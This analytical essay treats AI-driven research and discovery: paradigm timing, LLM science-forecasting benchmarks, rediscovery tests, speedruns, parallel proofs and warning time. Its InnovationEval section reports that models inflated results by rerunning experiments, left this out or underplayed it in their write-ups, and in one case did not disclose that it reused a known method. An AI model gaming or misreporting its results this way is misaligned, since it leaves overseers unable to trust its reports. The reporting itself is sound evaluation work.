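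It isn't clear that the improvement required a new insight. An outside audit concluded, and Epoch AI agreed, that a model could learn during the test only through its notes and the summaries it writes when its working memory fills up. Both methods were already available in July, and later models took better notes. Small choices about memory also mattered a lot. Making GPT-5.5 write its summaries earlier raised its score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives.

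The same is true of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than people on the levels it completed. Simon Willison, a software developer, notes that Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between turns, but 62.7% with the standard software.

Companies don't publish how they train these models, so outsiders can't tell whether a new training method lies behind the better notes. But many people had expected learning from experience to need a breakthrough, probably one that let a model keep changing its weights. Someone watching the journals for that breakthrough would have missed much of the improvement. An ability that forecasters identify as missing may therefore not require a new idea.

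### How long a paradigm lasts

Some critics of today's systems, including Yann LeCun and the psychologist Gary Marcus, think AGI will need a new paradigm, and people often conclude from this that AGI must be far away. In May 2026 Alexander replied in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a new paradigm might arrive quite soon. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

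The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose that a paradigm has lasted a years so far and will last L years in total, and that today is equally likely to fall at any point in its life. The fraction a/L is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. No successor will arrive in the next t years only if L is greater than a + t, which is the same as saying that a/L is less than a/(a + t). The chance of this is

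a / (a + t)

This equals one half when t = a, so the median remaining wait is the paradigm's present age. It equals three quarters when t = a/3, so there is a 25% chance of a successor within a third of that age. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, which gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as deep learning within about five years.

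The formula also has a long tail, giving a one-in-ten chance that transformers will have no successor for another 81 years. The chance of a successor in the coming year is 1/(a + 1), which is 10% for a nine-year-old paradigm and 5% for one aged 19. The formula's hazard rate therefore falls as the wait grows, whereas the true rate should rise if prerequisites are building up in the meantime.

The result depends mostly on which past advance somebody chooses. These are the later entries on Alexander's list, with their ages in 2026:

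| Latest comparable advance | Age in years | 25% chance of a successor within | 50% chance within | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 56% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years 4 months | 16 years | 24% |
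| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | about 20 years | 59 years | 8% |

The rows are supposed to differ, because larger advances are rarer. But people have to judge the size of an advance in retrospect, and they disagree. Alexander leaves out backpropagation, for example. Someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as important as the 1986 backpropagation paper would use an age of 40 and get a 25% chance of one within 13 years.

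The gaps between the entries from 1967 onwards are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. If progress really has been speeding up, the formula predicts too long a wait, and Alexander does expect the next advance to come sooner. He thinks growing numbers of researchers usually make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. But recent advances may seem larger than they are. A list written in 2060 might include the transformer and leave out chatbots trained on human feedback.

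The assumption that today is a random moment is also questionable, because people tend to discuss the next paradigm when the present one seems to be running out or when a promising rival has just appeared. The formula also doesn't define what counts as arrival. The transformer appeared in 2017, but ChatGPT came five years later, and the idea behind the next paradigm may already be published. Alexander expects a shorter delay next time because the computing power is already in place.

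His second argument doesn't fit well with the first. As long as larger language models keep getting better, he says, companies have little reason to risk money on something else. If progress stops, they will try the alternatives they already have and find one that works within a few months. On that view, the date of a new paradigm depends on when the old one stalls, and knowing the old one's age helps very little in predicting that.

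### Language models as forecasters of science

Language models have read far more research than any expert, so they might be better at predicting scientific advances. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on CUSP, a collection of 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The main results cover advances that came after each model's training data ended.

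GPT-5.4 was best at predicting how an advance would happen. Given four possible methods, it chose the right one 79% of the time. Without options, it proposed methods that were usually plausible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched what scientists had done. It was much worse at predicting whether an advance would happen. On questions that mixed real findings with altered versions, it was right 49% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time.

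GPT-5.4 gave dates that were 9.5 months too late on average, and only 15% of them were within three months of the correct date. For a question about a way of making painkillers work better without increasing their side effects, it predicted November 2029, but the correct answer was December 2025.

These dates are less bad than they look. CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, and GPT-5.4's training data ran to August 2025, so every correct date fell within about seven months after that. Nothing in the painkiller question indicated this. Someone who knew it could have answered "December 2025" every time and never been more than about three months out. The most accurate dates came from LLaMA 3.3, an older model that was last or nearly last on the other tasks. It tended to guess dates soon after its training data ended, which suited this set of questions.

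The yes-or-no results are harder to dismiss. Wu and colleagues also let the models search for material published before the models' training data ended. This helped, but a gap remained. Access to the earlier literature was evidently not enough for the models to distinguish findings that scientists were about to make from similar findings that they were not about to make.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests more open-ended forecasts. Its benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 machine learning topics, with twelve monthly cut-off dates for each. A model reads papers from before the cut-off and proposes five ideas, and another model checks whether any idea matches a paper from roughly the next four months. GPT-4.1 got at least one match 49% of the time when given recent abstracts, and 76% when given a short summary of recent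 research. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, reached 95% with summaries.

The average topic had 313 new papers to match, and the small model, Qwen2.5, made broader forecasts than GPT-4.1, so its matches don't show that it foresaw nearly everything. A broad forecast is more likely to match something but gives the reader less information. Li, Tang and colleagues don't know how much of the difference this explains. Many matches could also be small continuations of existing work, which researchers can often predict without help.

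Choosing between ideas that already exist may be easier. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of published methods and asked which method in each pair had scored higher on a particular benchmark. GPT-5 was right on 61% of the held-out pairs. A small model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77% after training on other pairs.

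A laboratory with a hundred ideas and enough chips to test ten could use such predictions to choose among them. But the training and test ideas in the main experiment came from the same years, so the small model may partly have learned which kinds of method worked best at the time. That knowledge would be least useful when a new insight changed which methods work best. Choosing correctly between two existing ideas also does not show when someone will think of a new one.

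AI systems are now much better at general forecasting than these results might suggest. In September 2026 they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26 in this comparison, which is a statistical tie.

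Part of the contrast is due to the age of the models. GPT-5.4 was the newest of the six models that Wu and colleagues tested, and the others included GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, whose training data ended in 2023. The strongest models of late 2026 might do considerably better on CUSP. The questions also differ. Questions in forecasting contests are often about things like elections and prices, where a forecaster can start from many similar cases and follow the news until the outcome is known. When the question is whether a laboratory will find a particular mechanism by December, there are few similar cases, and the most useful information may be in the laboratory's unpublished notebooks.

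## Experiments and observations: when AI systems look for the same idea

Clancy wanted to know how often a second scientific community, cut off from the first, would find the same important ideas. AI models are fairly close to such a community. A model's training data ends at a certain date, so researchers can take an idea that appeared later, block the model's internet access and see whether it finds the idea. They can also run the search many times, which is impossible with history. A rediscovery test requires models to make an advance, while CUSP asked them only to predict recent ones.

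If a model finds the idea, that suggests the idea was within reach of anyone with the same knowledge. A failure is harder to interpret, because either the idea was hard to find or the model was bad at looking. The table below assumes that half of all hidden ideas are within reach and half are remote. The chances in its first two rows are invented.

| | Strong searcher | Weak searcher |
|---|---|---|
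| Chance of finding an idea within reach | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of finding a remote idea | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that the idea was within reach, after a success | 92% | 91% |
| Chance that the idea was within reach, after a failure | 30% | 48% |

A success is strong evidence whoever does the searching. When a weak searcher fails, the estimate barely moves from 50%.

### A method that learns from its own mistakes

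Epoch AI ran a test of this kind called InnovationEval, summarised in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026). The hidden idea was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method published in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026).

SDPO addresses a weakness in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Under DeepSeek's rule, every token in an answer gets the same credit or blame, so if one wrong symbol makes a program fail, all the correct symbols get the same blame. But a computer that runs a faulty program usually reports what went wrong, such as a division by zero on line 73.

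SDPO uses that report. The model answers a question, and then the same model rereads its answer with the feedback in front of it. For each token, the training program compares two probabilities:

A = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely. In one of the paper's examples, a model is asked for a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and it writes a range ending at n + 1. It then gets feedback not to include n. If the model gave "+ 1" a probability of 0.8 before reading the feedback and 0.1 after, A for that token is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, while A for most of the other tokens stays close to zero. The model has used the feedback to locate its own mistake, without a stronger model pointing it out.

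On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised a small model's score to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of DeepSeek's method. SDPO reached the older method's final score with a quarter as many attempts.

Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them for a new training method to beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

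On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and left out improvements that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned. Owen and Bye report that Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own write-ups gave a better impression. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a method does nothing and its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Both models' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.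 Both write-ups also described their methods at length as if they were new and useful. A laboratory that relied on such reports would think it had many more insights than it did, and Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all the work.

### Was the idea hard, or the search poor?

SDPO looks like an idea that more than one team could have had. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) lists four papers from 2026 in which a model acts as its own teacher after seeing extra information. They weren't four independent discoveries, because Idan Shenfeld, the lead author of one, is also an author of the SDPO paper. But the ingredients were already public. Since 2009, researchers had studied how to train a model with information it won't have when it is used, and by 2024 they were having a stronger model grade a weaker model's own attempts, token by token.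 *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) already treats SDPO and a closely related method as examples of one "self-teacher" approach.

People were converging on the idea at about the time the models failed to find it, so the failure is better evidence about the models than about the idea.

By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention the method in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but stopped after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts scored as well as the original.

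If a model can't make a method work even with the paper in hand, it could have thought of the method unaided and then discarded it. Hinton nearly discarded backpropagation when the weights in his first program looked wrong. SDPO is also easy to get wrong, so a quick first trial might well fail. Hübotter and colleagues made it much more stable by changing the teacher only gradually and measuring disagreement in a particular way. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of this family of methods, warns that badly chosen extra information can make a reasoning model worse.

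InnovationEval has so far used one hidden idea and two models that had not seen it, so the 15% could easily have been quite different for another idea. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test, but each idea stays hidden from new models only briefly. SDPO appeared in January, and the best models knew about it by October.

Researchers could avoid this by training a model from scratch only on text written up to a chosen date. They might stop in May 2017 and ask for a better translation system, or stop in 1904 and ask about the speed of light. The idea would then stay hidden from the model for as long as they liked. But people had written much less by those dates, so the model would be weaker than today's best, and its failure to find the idea would be weaker evidence. The researchers would also have to keep out later editions and wrongly dated pages. They would still be choosing the question with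 hindsight, and asking for a translation system without recurrence, for example, gives away a good part of the transformer.

### Contests with a score

AI agents do much better in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible. People have been improving on each other's entries long enough to leave a detailed record of human progress. The tricks can also be useful outside the contest, as METR (2026) notes of Muon, a method for adjusting weights that came out of the speedrun and is now used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

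Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, describes 153 attempts by 18 models at one version. The AI company gave each agent eight powerful chips and no internet access. An agent could change how the program adjusted the network's weights but not the network itself, and its score was the number of training steps needed to reach the target. The starting program took 3,290 steps and the best human entry 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in 8.7 days, which closes

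(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 82%

of the gap. Claude Opus 5 closed 54%, Moonshot's Kimi K3 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%, while the weakest models closed less than 10%. Two attempts by the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after a day, or 8% of the gap, so Fable 5's lead is real but the order of the next two could be luck.

None of the attempts produced a fundamentally new method. Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all similar to published ones, and the models differed mainly in how carefully they tested ideas. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful idea because of errors in its own code. Better models repeated experiments with borderline results before deciding, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 tried combining pairs of changes that were harmful separately and found some that helped together.

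The agents also knew from the start that a better method existed. That kind of knowledge helped OpenAI's rivals a lot after o1, and the agents probably would not have searched for eight days without it.

AI agents have done worse in other versions of the contest. Prime Intellect reports that agents in NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress in about 2.7 days. The shorter time can't explain much of the difference, since Fable 5 had closed 41% of its gap after one day. The choice of models and the rules about what they may change probably matter more. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that the best models of the time struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints.

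With fewer restrictions, agents can briefly get ahead of people. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. One of them cut the step count to 2,930 when the human record was 2,990. By August, people had cut it to 2,600.

### Tuning and inventing

Fable 5 did far better than Sol in the speedrun but worse at finding a new training method. With so few runs, this may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that the two tests measure the same ability.

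Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) designed *MLS-Bench* to separate tuning from invention. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas of machine learning, from language models to weather prediction. In each task, an agent may rewrite only one component, such as the rule for adjusting weights. It can't make the network much bigger, train for longer or alter the scoring. It sees at least three good human methods at the start, including the best the team could reproduce, so recalling a famous paper won't help it beat them.

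The scoring rewards methods that work in more than one setting. In each setting, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. The task score is the geometric mean of these scores, which is the square root of their product for two settings or the cube root for three. A method that scores 0.9 in one setting and 0.1 in another therefore gets √0.09 = 0.3, below the best human method's 0.5.

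Agents were better at tuning than at inventing, and they did not reliably match the best human methods. Human experts who read the entries found that new mechanisms were rare and often poorly justified. Giving the agents more attempts, computing power or background reading did not remove the problem. However, Lyu and colleagues ran all 140 tasks on five models that are now several versions out of date, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

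In *shadow evaluations*, the agents have no score to aim for. Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that the agents did all of the engineering without help, and that the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers.

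The agents had more trouble carrying out their proposals than coming up with them. Some of the proposals closely resembled what the authors had done, and AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the reviewers found them impressive. But the agents gave up on their most ambitious aims within a day, after testing them on poor or artificial data. They responded to criticism by adding caveats, and both left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent.

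The reviewers knew a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers is also a very small sample, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own research. Even so, the agents' habit of abandoning a good direction after a bad first test matches what happened when Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO.

Tuning is easier than invention because each small gain is visible on its own. An agent changes one setting, sees that the model needs ten fewer steps, keeps the change and tries another. An invention may require several changes that do nothing, or do harm, until all of them are in place. An agent can test 100 possible changes individually, but they form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, so it needs some understanding of which combinations are worth trying.

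Having a score still helps a great deal. Anthropic had agents look for training methods that would stop a model from deceiving or flattering its users. The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers, and it worked on a model 4.5 times larger. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that implements hundreds of a model's ideas in code and tests them in parallel. With enough chips, a company could make up for poor judgement by trying nearly everything, at least where experiments are small and people already know what to measure.

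### One hypothesis, two refutations

The best examples of parallel discovery by AI come from mathematics and computer science. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which researchers had relied on for about 25 years.

The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. It has n statements that may be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "the first is true, or the fourth is false, or the ninth is true." The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2^n steps. Cleverer methods had made the exponent smaller, but only by a constant factor, and the hypothesis was that no method could do better than that. A method whose exponent grows more slowly than n would refute it. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, a puzzle with 100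 statements would take about 2^10 steps, or 1,024, instead of 2^100, or about 10^30.

OpenAI released its refutation on 26 October, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* says an internal Claude model found the core of its method on 16 October without human input. If that date is right, Anthropic can't have copied OpenAI's publication.

The date comes from Anthropic, though, and copying a publication is only one way of getting help. Somebody at a company decides which problem a model will work on and for how long. A rumour that a rival's model had made progress on 3-SAT would have been a good reason to keep going, even with no hint of the method. There is no evidence of such a rumour, but the published facts don't rule one out.

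The two refutations probably came within a few weeks of each other. If such discoveries had arrived at a constant average rate of one every 25 years, the chance of a second within a month of the first would have been about one in 300. The rate must have risen steeply, most likely because both companies had just built models capable of finding the answer. The missing prerequisite may have been a more capable searcher more than any piece of mathematics. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people could evidently find a proof once they knew one existed. They had spent years using the hypothesis to prove other results, which gave them little reason to try to refute it.

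Anthropic and OpenAI announced another parallel discovery on 5 December. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and affects algorithms now in use, according to The Record.

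This is much weaker evidence about timing than the refutations. The companies are withholding their methods and have not named the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weakness or two different ones. A joint statement also gives one date for both discoveries. And each company had reason to think the subject was promising. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (July 2026) describes an earlier attack by one of Anthropic's models on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme not yet in use. Any competitor who read about it would have known that such models could find weaknesses in cryptography.

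### Who knew what about Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. They work well in practice, but mathematicians did not know whether they could break down, with some quantity such as pressure becoming infinite (Fortune, 2026). On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Next Web reports that the company began work on 1 September and about 10,000 agents took 88 hours.

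The night before, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had announced that he and Levent Alpöge had proved a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. According to Scientific American, mathematicians widely saw this as a step towards Navier–Stokes. Judged by the dates alone, this looks as strong an example of simultaneous discovery as any on Merton's list.

Buckmaster says it was not a coincidence, and that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's coding tool, among others, so some of their mathematics had passed through the company's computers. OpenAI says Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported that month. Alpöge works for Anthropic, though the two men describe their work as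 a private collaboration.

Both sides also depended on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the approach that OpenAI's agents used. In this approach, the mathematician chooses an outside force that drives the fluid towards breakdown. Córdoba told Scientific American that he was "a little bit in shock". Darwin and Wallace similarly both drew on Malthus, although Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, unlike Malthus at that time, are still publishing.

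To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know when each side first had the decisive step, what data went into OpenAI's model, and why somebody at the company chose this problem on 1 September. The last may be the hardest to establish. Buckmaster and Alpöge had made real progress in mid-August after a slow year. A mention of it over lunch would leave no trace in any training data, but could have persuaded a company to spend millions of dollars on the problem. The two announcements might also have come a day apart if a company tried a famous open problem that week only because it had a new and much stronger model.

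Historians of the telephone had letters, patents and witnesses, but much of the evidence about AI discoveries is in company logs that outsiders can't see. Historians also can't find out where a model learned something by asking it.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the equations can break down with no outside force. According to Terence Tao, they had a great deal of help from AI. Their result went beyond OpenAI's and raised no similar question about who came first.

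### When the searchers resemble one another

Duplicate discoveries may become much more common than the 2–3% that Clancy gives for human scientists. The leading companies train their models on much the same text, and their staff read the same papers. In the speedrun, models from competing companies found the same improvements without seeing each other's work. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in recognising small photographs. In every attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made the same main change, cutting the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

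However, more duplicates don't necessarily mean more discoveries. If ten companies search independently and each has a 10% chance of finding a certain idea this year, the chance that at least one finds it is 65%, and about 40% of such discoveries will have more than one discoverer. If the companies' models are so alike that either all ten find the idea or none does, the chance that anyone finds it is only 10%, but every discovery will have ten discoverers.

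| | Independent searches | Identical searches |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that anyone finds the idea | 65% | 10% |
| Share of discoveries with two or more discoverers | 41% | 100% |

Merton would have read the right-hand column as proof that discoveries are inevitable, yet in that column no one finds the idea nine times out of ten. Real companies fall somewhere between the columns. Their models differed enormously in how much of the speedrun gap they closed, even when they had the same ideas. But two similar models finding the same idea is weaker evidence that it was ready to be discovered than two people with different educations finding it.

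The timing would also change. If discoveries depend mainly on how capable the models are, they should come in bursts soon after each new generation of models is ready, and several companies should make the same ones. Forecasters could then get some information from the dates of new models. Ideas that all the models tend to overlook would stay undiscovered until somebody used a different kind of model or a person happened to think of them.

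The cases from autumn 2026 are poor evidence of how common such duplicates are. The refutations and the cryptographic weaknesses became famous partly because two companies were involved, and nobody has counted the results that only one company found. Clancy made the same objection to lists of discoveries that more than one person made independently.

### From theorems to training methods

Language models have now solved problems that excellent mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and one has refuted a 25-year-old hypothesis. These results rule out one explanation for the disappointing tests above, that language models can't have original ideas, but they don't prove that a model can find the next transformer.

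Mathematics suits AI systems unusually well, though. A problem can be stated exactly and a computer can check a finished proof, so a model can make many failed attempts with little lost. When an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, it tried 650 ideas and none worked. He told it to try again, and his later messages were mostly encouragement. According to Anthropic, the model then spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself and produced a new lower bound on a related question.

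Nobody can write down the next AI insight in advance as a statement to prove. An idea for training has to show a benefit in noisy experiments, and Gundlach's results suggest that some of the most valuable ideas look unimpressive in small ones. Each attempt also uses chips. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. Giving each of them as much chip time as a single InnovationEval agent would take 30 million chip-hours.

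The tests of AI research, however, gave the models a tiny fraction of the effort that went into the famous proofs, so their failures don't show what a company could achieve with a serious attempt. Some AI problems are also close to mathematics. A faster way to multiply tables of numbers has an exact definition and a result that a computer can check, and a fast method for 3-SAT is itself an algorithm. Such insights may arrive early and more than once, while ideas that need a large training run to test will still have to wait until someone risks using chips on them.

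## How much warning an insight gives before its effects

Even when nobody predicts an insight, people may have time to prepare for its effects. Warning time runs from the first sign that an insight is coming, or has been found, to the capability it produces. For the transformer, warning time was more than five years if the capability that matters is a chatbot with millions of users. For reasoning models, outsiders who ignored the rumours had no warning, because OpenAI announced the method and the capability on the same day.

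### Where the time goes

Signs of an insight can appear before anybody has the full idea, as when researchers publish partial solutions or every laboratory complains about the same fault. The warning is long when the problem is well known and people can solve it in pieces, as with the slowness of recurrent networks. There is almost no warning when nobody knows there is anything to find. Signs help only the people who recognise them at the time, and hardly anyone recognised Parikh's paper as one.

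After someone states an idea, it still has to be shown to work. This took about fifteen years for backpropagation, but the papers that introduced the variational autoencoder also showed that it worked. The wait is shorter when experiments need few resources. It is longer when researchers doubt the idea or lack something it depends on, such as a base model good enough to get some answers right.

The first demonstration of an insight usually uses a small system, while the effects that worry people mostly come from large ones. A developer that has to build data centres first will need years to scale up. If the chips are already running, the minimum delay is the length of the training run, which may be only weeks or months.

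Then there is a period when the developer has a working system and nobody else knows. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Competition shortens this period, while safety testing and secrecy lengthen it. Unlike the other delays, this one doesn't help outsiders. They can prepare while a company builds a data centre, but while a working system is kept secret, they don't know that they should be preparing.

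### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about 65 months later.

| Period | Months | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to June 2018 | 12 | Trying the design on plain text prediction, which led to OpenAI's first GPT |
| June 2018 to May 2020 | 23 | Scaling, from GPT's 117 million weights to GPT-3's 175 billion |
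| May 2020 to January 2022 | 20 | Training GPT-3 to follow instructions |
| January to November 2022 | 10 | More training of the same kind, and turning the model into a product |

Scaling was the main work for only 23 of the 65 months, a little over a third. Some scaling also took place in the other periods, but the base model behind ChatGPT had finished training by early 2022, so a wait for chips did not hold up the product in its last months.

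A shortage of hardware doesn't fully explain the 23 months either. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, some 14,000 times as many as the largest model in the transformer paper. Nvidia's V100 chip, announced a month before that paper, could do roughly 28 trillion useful operations a second on this kind of work. One chip would therefore have needed

3.1 × 10^23 / 2.8 × 10^13 ≈ 1.1 × 10^10 seconds

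or about 350 years, and 4,200 chips would have needed a month. A large company could probably have bought that many in 2018. But few people then had a good reason to think that a model a thousand times larger would be worth the money, and Kaplan's scaling laws did not appear until January 2020.

ChatGPT also needed the idea of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published a version of this in the same month as the transformer, but they used it on simulated robots and video games. OpenAI later applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, which it announced in January 2022. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The five years from the transformer to ChatGPT are therefore a poor guide to the normal delay after one insight, since they include the development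 of a second.

Specialists had plenty of warning, because they could try GPT-3 from the summer of 2020, but many made little use of it. Buck recalls that the reaction to ChatGPT seems to have surprised everyone, including the people who worked on it.

The wait for chips would be much shorter now. Ten thousand H100s could repeat GPT-3's training in about a day. But the largest training runs have also grown, so a developer would still need more than a day to use a new idea at today's full scale.

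### How fast ideas spread

DeepSeek released R1, which anyone could download, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. DeepSeek could move so quickly partly because it already had a strong base model and enough chips to train it further.

Other open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have followed after similar delays. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as well as an open-weight model to when the open-weight model came out. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, R1 was 130 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows daily until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

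Other measurements give longer gaps. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can prepare, deliberately or not, for questions they have seen. Buck adds that open-weight models probably learned a good deal from closed models' answers. If so, the methods of open-weight developers are further behind than the gap in scores.

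These figures all measure imitation, which is easier than discovery because the imitator already knows that the target can be reached. If the field took two years to find one insight and thirty years to find another, but rivals copied each in three months, the figure would be the same for both. A forecaster can use these figures to estimate roughly how long the first company will have a capability to itself, but not how long everyone will wait for the next discovery.

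It also leaves out the time before the first company's release. For o1, that was nearly ten months, counting from the first press reports on OpenAI's Q* project. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about the method, so even the leading company may not know how large its lead is.

### Stronger models behind closed doors

The part of the process that the public can't see may be getting longer. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who describe unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future models inside the company permanently. An unreleased version of Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the public learned of the model's mathematical ability before they could use it.

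Anthropic began using Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. But the company published test results after about one month, as Buck points out, so outsiders lost much less than four months of warning.

Buck guesses that, for a well-connected safety researcher, working at a leading AI company would be about as informative as seeing two and a half months into the future. He says this is close to the median estimate of the company staff he asked. He thinks most of the useful secrets concern safety training and how the companies behave, and that new algorithms have mattered less. He expects the advantage of working inside to grow if one company gets far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals.

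Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, gives further reasons to expect this. Releasing a model takes a lot of work on safeguards, legal questions and products, which slows the company's work on its next model. If progress speeds up, a delay of the same length hides a larger difference in capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop a stronger one. Patel would require the company to release the model to the public during that time.

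Safety rules can reduce the public's warning. California's SB 53 requires a risk assessment before a large developer releases a frontier model, and AI Futures Notes raises the concern that such rules delay public release without delaying internal use. The law also makes companies report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally, so state officials may get a warning that the public does not.

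### A small group and a brain-like algorithm

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argued that the insight that leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially all intellectual work, might come with almost no visible lead-up. He expects superintelligence to come from a learning algorithm like the one in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, rather than from language models. Nobody has yet worked out that algorithm, and he guesses that this will take 5 to 25 years. But once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he thinks superintelligence could follow within two years, possibly during the same training run.

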